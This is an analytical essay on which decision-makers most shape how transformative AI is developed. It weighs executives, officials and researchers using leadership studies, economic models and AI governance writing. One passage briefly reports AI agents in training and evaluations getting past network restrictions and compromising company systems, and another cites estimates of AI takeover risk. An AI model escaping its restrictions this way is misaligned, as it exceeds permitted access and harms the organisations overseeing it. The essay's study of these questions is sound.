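# Which Decision-Makers Matter Most for How Transformative AI Is Developed and Governed

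## The question and the people it concerns

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and a few governments set the terms on which those companies buy chips and sell their products. One view is that how advanced AI turns out depends mostly on the people in charge of these organisations. This view combines two claims. The first is that the ability and judgement of executives, officials and other decision-makers who don't do the research shape the outcome more than the ability of the best researchers does. The second is that the distribution of ability and judgement in the population cannot change much before advanced AI arrives, so roughly the people alive now will have to make the decisions.

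How much the claim about time matters depends on the claim about influence. Suppose a more capable generation could take over in ten years. If competition between companies determines nearly everything, better leaders would change almost nothing, and it would hardly matter whether they came in time. If one executive's good judgement can avert a disaster, a fixed supply of judgement is a serious constraint. Even then, it would also matter who holds power. A population changes over generations, but few people hold real power over AI, and an election or a board vote can replace one of them in a day.

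Three other views conflict with the claim about influence. Some people think elite researchers matter most, because nobody can release or regulate a system until someone knows how to build it. Others think competition and institutions leave any individual little to decide. A newer view is that AI systems now do so much of the work that the balance of influence between executives and researchers is shifting.

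### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The definition comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wanted a broader term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work). His definition specifies how large the change must be but not what kind of system causes it.

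Luke Muehlhauser (2019) writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition took it too lightly. It reminded them of the "fourth industrial revolution", a business phrase for something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. The term is still imprecise. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) consider different levels of transformation. One of their lesser cases is mass surveillance, which could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments. They write that whether it does depends more on politics than on technology, a distinction that directly affects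 which decision-makers matter.

An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated capability. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. Company heads have since made much bolder forecasts. Tharin Pillay (2025) reported in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expected AI to do most cognitive work as well as humans within four years.

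Decision-makers are the executives, board members, investors, officials and politicians who have authority over money, computing power, the release of AI systems, law or force, but who do not do the technical research. Elite researchers are the few scientists and engineers who can make the best AI systems more capable or safer. They stand out partly for their research taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and interpreting the results. Many work at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models of their time.

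Ability means what tests of reasoning and measured performance capture. It does not include good values, and an able executive with bad aims may do more harm than a mediocre one. Judgement is skill at weighing uncertain evidence and choosing well, which includes knowing how far to trust one's own beliefs. A person can have high ability and poor judgement. The population distribution of either is its spread over everyone alive, not just the few in powerful positions. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is 15 points on IQ tests, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

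### Who decides what

Private companies hold most of the authority over advanced AI. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Anaïs Daly, 2026) cites a Stanford University finding that industry produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025. Companies therefore make many of the largest choices, including what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, treats the shift of authority from public to private hands as the main limit on existing institutions, though some states still control chokepoints such as advanced chips.

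Inside the companies, people still hold the largest decisions. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, place the costly go/no-go choices with chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the "scaling officers" who apply a company's safety policy. Nobody holds the pace of the whole industry. Each company can slow itself and none can slow the others, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) put it in *Who Can Say No?*

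| Decision | Who makes it | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Chief scientists and senior researchers, with growing help from AI agents | Computing power, executives' priorities |
| Training budget | Chief executives and boards | Investors, long-term computing contracts |
| Release | Chief executives, scaling officers, safety committees | Rivals' launch dates |
| Pace | Each company for itself, nobody for the industry | Rival companies and countries |
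| Chip exports | National governments, above all the US executive branch | Changes of administration |
| Law | Legislatures and heads of government | National borders, companies' cooperation |

The two rows for governments are less certain than they look. One US administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a broad set of controls on where AI chips could go. The next declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the controls on advanced chips. As for law, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (James Görgen, 2026) describes a White House lunch on 29 September 2026 at which AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions.

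The row for research direction is changing fastest. Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, according to company figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and a human's only meaningful job was to set the direction. But Pistillo and colleagues find that decision-making is less automated than doing the work or reviewing it.

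Decision-makers and researchers also overlap. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before running Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry. A chief scientist does both jobs in the same week. The workable rule is to classify people by the task they are doing. Amodei acts as a decision-maker when he approves a release, but he was acting as a researcher when he wrote a paper on how models improve with size. The rule does not settle every case, because an executive's good judgement may come from years of research, and a success then counts for both groups.

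Mackenzie Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now, and the Public Isn’t in the Room*, describes a handful of executives and officials who make the high-stakes decisions without political accountability. Austin's complaint is about legitimacy, and it fairly describes who signs off on these decisions, but a person can sign off on a decision without having had any real alternative.

### What it takes for a person to matter

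Political scientists faced this problem long ago when studying presidents and generals. In *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, Fred Greenstein (1967) split it into two tests. "Action dispensability", or room to act, concerns how far the outcome would have differed if the person in the position had acted differently. "Actor dispensability", or replaceability, concerns how far another person in the same position would have acted the same way. Greenstein noted that, strictly, "dispensable" describes someone's personal characteristics rather than the person. As a rough check, he suggested imagining how the other available people would have performed in comparable circumstances.

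A decision-maker can pass one test and fail another, as in this invented case. Vera runs the only company with a certain powerful model, and the model has a dangerous flaw. If she releases it now, the chance of a serious accident is 12 percent. If she waits three months for a repair, it is 2 percent. Vera has plenty of room to act, since her choice changes the risk by ten percentage points, and she waits. But her board has a firm rule about such flaws, and anyone else who might plausibly have had the job would have waited too. Vera is therefore fully replaceable, and her personal qualities made no difference. If the rule were slightly looser, so that one in ten of the other candidates would have released the model, having Vera in the job would lower the expected risk by one percentage point, a tenth of the difference between releasing and waiting.

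If a rival has an equally flawed model ready the same week, Vera's decision to wait would barely reduce the accident risk, even though she may be the only executive in the industry willing to wait and therefore irreplaceable.

So a leader's ability has to affect the leader's actions, and those actions have to affect the outcome. Stephen Walker's *Binary Role Theory and Levels of Role Change in World Politics* (2022) describes the same two steps for personality, which it says contributes to outcomes indirectly. The political scientist Gautam Mukunda combines both steps in one measure. He defines a leader's impact as the difference between what happened and what would have happened under the most likely alternative leader (quoted in Leading Blog's *Do Leaders Really Matter?*, 2012). The same comparison applies to researchers. If a second team would have found the same method four months later,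 the first team's brilliance made the method available four months sooner.

Walker lists conditions from earlier work in political psychology under which personality matters more: the person holds a strategic position, the situation is ambiguous or unstable, there are no clear precedents or routine duties, and the task calls for spontaneous or unusually effortful behaviour. Much of this seems to fit the position of a frontier AI company's head. Urgency does not necessarily make personality matter more. Writers at the political science site Good Authority argue that leaders are interchangeable when decisions are routine and also when, in Robert Jervis's phrase, the "room is on fire" and everyone can see the way out. Individual differences matter in the many situations between these extremes. An essay from the University of Virginia's Batten School argues that almost any US president would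 probably have invaded Afghanistan in 2001, but that the same was not true of Iraq in 2003.

Judgements like these depend on imagining what would have happened otherwise, because nobody can rerun 2003 with a different president. The best substitute is a natural experiment, in which an event researchers don't control, such as a leader's sudden death, changes one thing almost at random and lets them see its effect.

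Speeding AI up is different from making it go well, and a person can be very good at one while doing nothing for the other. Evidence that someone changed when transformative AI arrives is therefore weak evidence that they improved or worsened the result. A researcher who halves the cost of training, for example, brings the same systems forward, along with whatever dangers they carry. Executives disagree about whether speed helps or harms. Sundar Pichai of Google has said that the biggest risk could be missing out. Amodei, whom Pillay quotes, feels that "almost every decision I make is balanced on the edge of a knife", because building too fast may mean humanity loses control and building too slowly may mean authoritarian countries win. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that by September 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies were saying in public that capabilities were improving too quickly.

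### Where the question came from

*Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, which Muehlhauser posted to the online forum LessWrong in June 2013, asked whether elite decision-makers could be trusted with human-level AI without special efforts by people already worried about it. At the time, Muehlhauser headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

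Muehlhauser had four reasons for concern. Otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety. Many who had believed AI was close had not taken safety seriously. Elites had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. AI might also arrive suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

The post weighed these against an argument for hope, whose basic structure came from the researcher Carl Shulman. In this argument, visible signals will probably come before human-level AI, because performance in fields such as vision, speech and games mostly improves smoothly. Elites will probably act on those signals, as they did on asteroids, and self-interest will push them harder than it does on climate change. Their measures will be enough, partly because leaders can find the best experts by crude markers such as Nobel Prizes and partly because early AI systems can help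 with safety. Muehlhauser doubted every step. He put the chance of no visible signals above 10 percent, argued that elites often fail to act despite ample warning, and thought their measures would likely fall short.

The signals came between May and July 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of another firm, Hugging Face. Shulman's argument now depends on the later steps, and a "morally binding" commitment with no outside enforcement does little to begin them.

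On 15 June 2013 Muehlhauser followed with *Elites and AI: Stated Opinions*, which gave "probably not" as his answer at the time and collected what others had said. He warned that the sample did not represent any particular group, and one commenter called it "very locally biased", so the reasons people gave are more useful than a count of their opinions.

Some of the people he quoted based their view on the quality of those in charge. Ken Taylor, a Stanford philosopher, expected superhuman AI to emerge in a world where "we make a mess out of everything". Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought instead that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, and pointed out that the world had used only two nuclear weapons out of more than ten thousand. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, saw dishonesty and fear in the handling of nuclear weapons,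 but took hope from the US decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally.

Others argued that incentives would shape how AI is developed. The economist James Miller imagined the US and Chinese militaries each choosing to develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly. Going quickly gives each side a much better chance of being first if its rival goes slowly, and keeps it from falling behind if its rival also goes quickly. Both therefore hurry, although both would be safer if neither did. Robin Hanson, also an economist, called Miller's assumptions extreme but gave no reasons. Anna Salamon of MIRI thought the incentives favored caution, since nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone. The researcher Paul Christiano expected years of warning and a series of control problems, each only slightly harder than the one before, with strong economic reasons to solve them.

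The two most pessimistic people doubted that any response would be enough. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, expected elites to scramble at the last minute, when it would be too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI held that no competitive or political system would make a world of competing AIs safer than getting a single AI right. Muehlhauser took that as extreme scepticism about politicians, but a commenter pointed out that this is a stretch, because the remark concerns competing AIs.

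Miller's generals could be geniuses and they would still race. That exposes a gap between Muehlhauser's question and the claim about influence. He asked whether elites would do well enough, and "probably not" is compatible with their ability mattering enormously or hardly at all. (The claim about time has a neighbour in his writing too: a separate post that year discussed raising human intelligence as one way to improve the odds.)

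MIRI then asked Sinick to study how policy-makers had handled comparable problems, and published the results that September in *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013). Sinick and Muehlhauser listed six features that would make a past case informative, including an unpredictable threat, little prior experience, a hard problem of global coordination and a strong personal stake for the policy-makers. Climate change was a poor match because its harms fall mostly on poor people far from power. The 2008 financial crisis was closer, since it hurt many powerful people, yet they failed to foresee and prevent it. Sinick blamed overconfidence and neglect of unlikely disasters, citing the officials who ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing. These were failures of judgement by highly able people, but responsibility was also split among agencies that each treated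 the problem as someone else's job, which better personal judgement alone would not fix.

Sinick, who had been optimistic in June, concluded that the crisis was a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would cope. His evidence was thin and came mainly from one book, by the former Federal Reserve vice chairman Alan Blinder. The most promising evidence for the optimistic view was the response to chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, where governments may have acted surprisingly quickly, though Sinick had summarised only the first hundred pages of a book on that case.

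## Theoretical arguments for executives and officials, for researchers, and for neither

Sinick's cases show officials coping well or badly. They don't show how much a better official would have changed, or whether a better scientist would have changed more. To compare the two, it helps to put them on one scale. Greenstein's tests, room to act and replaceability, supply part of it. The rest is what ability adds and what is at stake:

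influence = what ability adds × room to act × stake × (1 − replaceability)

The contribution of ability is how much more likely an excellent person is than a mediocre one to get the job right. Room to act is the number of percentage points by which getting the job right lowers the risk. Replaceability is the share of the excellent person's advantage that the next candidate would also have brought.

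In a hypothetical example, a company's new model may have a dangerous flaw, and the chief executive has to decide whether to hold it back. An excellent executive makes the right decision 80 percent of the time and a mediocre one 50 percent, and the right decision lowers the chance of a disaster by 4 percentage points. The board's other candidates would have brought 75 percent of the excellent executive's advantage over a mediocre one, so only the remaining 25 percent counts as the excellent executive's influence. That influence lowers the chance of disaster by 0.30 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.30 percentage points.

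The company's leading researcher is trying to invent a test that detects such flaws. An excellent researcher has a 40 percent chance of succeeding in time and a mediocre one has a 10 percent chance, a difference of 0.30. If used, the test would also lower the chance of disaster by 4 points, but the company is only 50 percent likely to use it, so the researcher's room to act is 2 points. Other teams would have supplied 60 percent of the excellent researcher's advantage, which leaves 40 percent. The result is 0.30 × 2 × 0.40, or 0.24 points. Both cases involve the same disaster, so the stake doesn't affect the ranking.

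| Case | Executive's influence (points) | Researcher's influence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| A rival releases a similar model, halving the executive's room to act | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| The company is certain to use the test | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| The executive's replaceability rises from 75 to 85 percent | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| The researcher's replaceability rises from 60 to 90 percent | 0.30 | 0.06 |

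The ranking is most sensitive to replaceability. If the executive's replaceability rises from 75 to 80 percent, the two rank equally, because the executive's distinctive contribution falls by a fifth, from 25 to 20 percent. People disagree about replaceability by far more than five points, so plausible numbers can produce either ranking.

The two people are also less independent than the formula implies. Half of the researcher's potential effect depends on whether the company uses the test, and the executive may make that decision. But a rival can copy a good test, while one company's decision to wait doesn't change the rival's model.

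### Budgets, law and political will

The main argument that executives and officials matter most is that they have more freedom to act. Researchers' ideas protect nobody until an executive adopts them or an official requires every company to adopt them.

Many such ideas remain unused. Biosecurity experts have long wanted DNA suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The US government's AI Action Plan mentions screening, but it was still not mandatory as of mid-2026. The highest score in the nonprofit SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management was 35 percent. A company that copied the best practices already in use at any company would have scored 59 percent. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has said that about forty known measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove most of the danger from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not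 intend). He has become much less hopeful that companies will have the time or willingness to adopt them.

If that is right, political will is the scarce resource. One advocate who lobbies officials estimates that it depends on the beliefs of 100 to 1,000 people, mostly those who make, enforce and publicly explain policy, along with some people inside AI companies. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, estimates the risk of AI systems taking over at about 45 percent in a world much like today's and about 19 percent with enough political will for a strong, enforced international agreement to slow down. These estimates are rough, since he earlier put the second at 7 percent.

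People who lobby officials have an interest in believing that officials are what matters. The argument also concerns what officials believe more than how able they are. A very clever minister who has never heard anyone explain how a company could lose control of its AI may need good briefings more than a higher IQ. And if nobody yet knows how to make a far more capable system safe, a determined government will use up the existing ideas and have to wait for researchers.

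*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, gives the most detailed picture of what determined governments might do. In it, action by the US and Chinese governments delays the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation and not a prediction.

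The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed co-author, explains how the plan works in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is possible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for giant data centres, which are hard to hide. The group estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The chips would go to licensed sites where each country's auditors could check what the other was doing, so neither would have to trust the other.

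With the audits in place, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. They pause in the mid-2030s, when the systems are about as capable as the greatest human minds, and spend years using those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. They can't wait indefinitely because, by the group's calculation, a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would gain a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade.

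Ten years would be a very long time to act, but the scenario gets those years partly by assumption. Other countries follow their own interests, while America, as Alexander admits, is wise "by narrative fiat". A series of alarming episodes persuades the US government to seek the treaty, and trustworthy AI forecasters later help voters and politicians choose well. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, told Axios, in *First look*, that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that is "probably not going to listen". *AI 2040* therefore makes a good case that two governments could slow AI if they chose to, but it offers almost no evidence about whether more capable leaders would be more likely to make that choice.

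Officials also couldn't carry out the plan alone, because engineers would need another year or two to finish the monitoring technology. Researchers could shorten the treaty's life by finding a way to train a dangerous system on the sort of hardware a university owns, since a few hidden computers would then be enough to cheat.

### Scarce researchers

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025, argues that technical staff hold the power because their skills are in short supply. An accomplished AI technologist once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number had grown by the time of writing, but very few people could extend what the best models do, while thousands could do most jobs at an ordinary technology company. An AI company that loses its best scientists can't replace them quickly, because training new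 ones takes years.

Researchers' pay is consistent with this account. The commentary reports packages of $5 million or more a year for standout researchers, and offers have since gone much higher. According to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Staff have also used their bargaining power by resisting military contracts and asking the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own employer. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together and got their dismissed chief executive reinstated.

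The commentary also suggests that staff may care more about the risks than their bosses, because they hear more criticism and have less reason to maximise the share price. That may be true, but it is a claim about values and would hold even if executives and researchers were equally able.

The commentary concedes several limits. Perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model they think is too risky. Company leaders control the money for training, which can cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars per model. Some people have resigned after finding they could not change their company's direction, and others, often with similar ideas, take their place.

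These concessions fit the formula well. A company carries on if one of 100 irreplaceable people leaves, but it may have to stop if all 100 do. Researchers are scarce as a group, but each is fairly replaceable, so most of their power depends on acting together. The commentary therefore proposes seats on company boards and formal staff councils. A chief executive, by contrast, can delay a release without first persuading colleagues to act together.

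The author is a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, evidently Roy Bahat, the head of the investment firm Bloomberg Beta. Bahat chairs a business roundtable on organised labour and teaches a course on the subject at Berkeley, according to Brookings' profile page, *Roy Bahat*. An investor sees the competition for talent up close, but can also profit when star employees leave to found companies. He says that executives at AI companies agree with him in private, which readers cannot check.

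A newer objection is that staff are losing bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work, because the work is less likely to stop without them. If AI agents could keep most of the research going during a walkout, threatening one would achieve less. Power would shift to whoever controls the computers the agents run on, usually the executives.

How much leverage researchers lose depends on which work people still do. Suppose agents do three-quarters of a company's research. If the remaining quarter can wait, a walkout reduces the company's progress by a quarter. But if that quarter includes choosing which experiments to run, and the agents choose badly, a walkout could still stop nearly all useful progress. The few people with excellent research taste would then be more valuable than before, even as most of their colleagues lost leverage.

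### Competition

Perhaps neither group has much more choice than Miller's racing generals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this idea with three companies.

The companies start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish when they have AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, and a larger share lets it finish sooner. Going slower gives safety research more time to accumulate knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, from 33 percent if all three finish together to 55 percent if it finishes a year before both rivals.

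Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, then asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company will accept it. The answer is the company's "hurdle":

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, three. The monthly discount rate r is 0.25 percent and measures how much the companies prefer earlier profits. The contest sensitivity κ is 0.075 and measures how strongly an earlier finish improves the odds of winning. Gan sets π, the prize's share of the industry's final value, at one half.

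A company that finishes a month sooner keeps the whole benefit of earlier profits, r, and gains better odds of the prize, worth κ × (N − 1) × π ÷ N. It counts only one Nth of the danger that its speed adds. Setting its gain equal to its share of the danger, and multiplying both by N, gives the formula. With Gan's numbers the hurdle is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. (Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small.)

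If a rule slowed all three companies equally, their odds of winning the prize would not change, and the decision to slow down would take all the danger into account. The hurdle would then be r, or 0.25 percent, 33 times lower than under competition. The companies finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe under competition, compared with 69 months and a 6 percent chance under the common rule.

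These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, so the two works are not independent evidence. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to match. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent instead of 75, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

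The model is still useful for asking which inputs a leader can change. Gan doesn't assign these inputs to particular people, so the middle column below is an interpretation.

| Change from the three-company race | Who might make it | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75% |
| One company cuts capability research from 50 to 10 percent of its computing power | One chief executive | 68% |
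| One company cuts it almost to zero | One chief executive with a very patient board | 57% |
| Safety research becomes 25 percent more productive at every company | Researchers who share their methods | 66% |
| Every company raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power | All the chief executives, or a regulator | 54% |
| Two companies race instead of three | Governments or investors | 53% |
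| Finishing early matters half as much for winning the prize | Governments or large customers | 49% |
| A common rule delays everyone by up to 12 months | Governments | 47% |
| A common rule has no time limit | Governments | 6% |

Even here, one executive could cut the risk by 7 points. That would be a remarkable achievement for one person, though the same change at all three companies would cut the risk by more than three times as much. Gan's executives never make such a change alone, because each pursues the same payoff. The model can't show that leaders' judgement is unimportant, because it leaves out differences in judgement. It does show the obstacles an unusually cautious leader would face. By Gan's formula, a company that almost stopped its research would have about a 1 percent chance at the prize, and its board would have good reason to replace that leader.

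Short delays reduce a company's chance of winning much less. Anthropic recently put off training its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, finishing six weeks late would lower a company's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 31 percent. If the real race resembles this model, executives have more freedom to pause briefly than they sometimes suggest.

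Researchers can also lower the risk, but companies in Gan's model respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, so they would still race to some extent.

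The largest reductions in the table require government action. Competition is therefore a much stronger argument against the influence of a single chief executive than against that of officials, who can change the conditions under which companies compete. The executives' White House commitment sets no limit on speed, so each company in Gan's model still gains as much as before by hurrying. Governments can also race each other. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, whereas *AI 2040* begins with a treaty because of them.

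Competition doesn't always force companies to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. When the firms are level, both pause without any government telling them to if their systems are not too far beyond what is safe, but both race if their systems are further beyond it. Pausing is easier to sustain when safety research advances quickly, when the danger is greater and when firms care more about later profits. Researchers influence the pace of safety research, and an executive who can persuade investors to be patient influences how much weight later profits get. Executives may also hurry more than their interests require, since *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players took more risks when they were behind.

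### Executive pay and the measurement of talent

Economists have a separate reason to doubt that individual executives matter much. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, Gabaix and Landier (2008) assume that a given amount of talent raises a company's value by the same percentage whatever its size. That percentage is worth more money at a larger company, so the largest companies outbid the others for the best executives. By comparing pay with company size, they can infer how much talent differs among top executives.

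Top chief executives differ very little in talent. In one example, the 250th-largest US company is worth $25 billion and has the 250th-best chief executive. Hiring the best chief executive in the country for a year, at no extra cost, would raise the company's value by about 0.016 percent, or $4 million. Yet the best executive earns more than six times as much as the 250th. At a company worth $1.75 trillion, the same 0.016 percent is about $280 million, so a tiny advantage can justify enormous pay.

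The reasoning doesn't depend much on the details of the model. Suppose a better executive would cost the $25 billion company an extra $25 million. The company would profit by hiring that person if they could raise its value by more than 0.1 percent. It doesn't hire them, so the market must expect a smaller improvement.

This is evidence about replaceability in the influence formula. Owners seem to regard the best executive and the 250th-best as close substitutes. Either could still ruin the company quickly, so the result is little evidence about room to act. It also compares only people who reached the top of large companies, and a mediocre person in the same job might do far worse.

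Gabaix and Landier add that they can measure only the talent the market perceives, and that the true spread is "surely greater". Young technology companies may also depend more on their leaders than mature companies of the same size. The method assumes that companies bid competitively for executives, but critics think executives exploit weak boards to overpay themselves. Later data gave the competitive account some support. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found that pay fell by 28 percent as company values fell by 17 percent between 2007 and 2009, and that both then rose by about a fifth. The account fits the years from 1936 to 1970 badly, because executive pay hardly changed during that time.

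The same arithmetic weakens the argument from researchers' pay. An offer of $250 million over four years is $62.5 million a year. A company worth $1.75 trillion would recover that if the researcher raised its value by 0.004 percent a year. The offer therefore doesn't prove that the researcher is vastly better than the next candidate.

Company value is a poor measure of safety because it leaves out most of the people a disaster would harm. Suppose an executive at the $1.75 trillion company can release a model early, which would add $20 billion to the company's value but carry a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that bankrupts the company and costs everyone else $100 trillion. Shareholders' expected loss from the disaster is $1.75 billion, so they come out about $18 billion ahead, while everyone else's expected loss is $100 billion. An executive with the judgement to refuse would leave the company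 worth about 1 percent less than a reckless one would. Gabaix and Landier's measure would therefore rate the careful executive lower, by about 65 times the gap between the best chief executive and the 250th.

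## Natural experiments and statistical studies of political and business leaders

An executive's pay reflects what the board expects from that person, which can be wrong. Other researchers have studied what happens to a country or company when its leader changes. They mostly look at economic growth and profit, which governments and companies record every year.

### Why a leader's record shows so little

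Luck can easily produce an excellent record, so leaders can't simply be credited with whatever happened while they were in charge. In American professional football, the best first season by any head coach was Adam Walsh's with the Rams in 1945, but he had a mediocre second season and never coached professionally again. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, simulated leagues in which all coaches were equally good, and in 62 percent of them at least one coach began as well as Walsh did. They needed five seasons of results before they could show that any coach in the league's history was better than average.

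Trends cause a similar mistake, since a president who takes office two years into a boom gets credit for the rest of it. The timing of departures can also mislead, because results affect how long leaders stay in office. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* cites evidence that coups are less likely when growth is good and that US presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession. If voters re-elect lucky presidents and dismiss unlucky ones, the longest-serving presidents will tend to have good records even if no president affects the economy.

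Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much every national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. In their simulations, leaders' true contributions to annual growth have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, while luck moves growth by about 5 points from year to year. Averaging over a four-year term reduces the effect of luck to 2.5 points, which is still larger than the differences between leaders. Average growth in office was a less accurate estimate of a leader's contribution than assuming that every leader contributed nothing. Their best estimate credits a leader with only about a sixth of the gap between that leader's record and the typical one, so a leader whose country grew 3 points faster than expected is credited with half a point. Even with this estimate, they could distinguish the contributions of only about 45 of 650 leaders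 from zero.

### Deaths in office

Finding out whether leaders matter in general is easier than identifying which ones do. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Jones and Olken studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of these deaths should be unrelated to the economy. They left out assassinations, which economic trouble might provoke. Their data covered 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and included 57 deaths they could use.

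Growth changed sharply after some of the leaders' deaths. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death. But striking examples are easy to find in a list of 57 deaths, and growth hardly changed after many of the others.

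Jones and Olken therefore compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death. The two averages would differ somewhat by chance even if leaders made no difference. How much depends on how noisy growth is, and in these countries its standard deviation was about 6 points. The rest of the calculation goes roughly like this:

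- A five-year average has a variance of 36 ÷ 5 = 7.2, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 14.4.
- The actual variance around leaders' deaths was 31 percent higher than chance predicts, an excess of about 4.5.
- Two leaders contribute to that excess, the one who died and the successor. Each accounts for about 2.25, and the square root of 2.25 is 1.5.

A country that replaces an average leader with one who is a standard deviation better can expect to grow about 1.5 percentage points faster each year. After ten years it would be 16 percent richer than otherwise. This calculation assumes that leaders are no more similar to their predecessors than to any other leader. If they are more similar, leaders matter more than the estimate implies.

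Growth didn't rise or fall on average after these deaths, which makes sense if the leaders who died were no better or worse than their successors. Jones and Olken also reran their analysis as if each death had happened five or six years earlier, and found nothing unusual. Their evidence is good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, a result this strong would turn up about 6 percent of the time on one of their tests and 2 percent on the other.

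The effect of leaders on growth came from autocracies. Across the deaths of 29 autocrats, a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. The effect was largest among the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties. The deaths of 22 democratic leaders were followed by exactly as much variation in growth as would be expected by chance. But with only 22 deaths, chance alone typically moves the measured variance by about 30 percent in either direction, which is as large as the whole excess variance in the full sample. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect of democratic leaders.

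Berry and Fowler also object that an unexpected death may disrupt a government no matter who takes over. In their simulations, even modest disruption from a change of leader can make this kind of test detect differences between leaders where none exist. But their simulated test compares each year with the one before and puts all the disruption in the new leader's first year, which Jones and Olken mostly exclude. Growth also rose slightly after autocrats died, and the effect for autocrats remained when Jones and Olken dropped two more years. Disruption probably doesn't explain much of that effect.

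### Educated leaders and able monarchs

In this work, "leader quality" means anything about a leader that raises growth, which could include honesty or a belief in free markets as well as ability. If ability had a 0.3 correlation with leader quality, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability would correspond to 0.45 percentage points more growth a year, compared with 1.5 for the same increase in leader quality.

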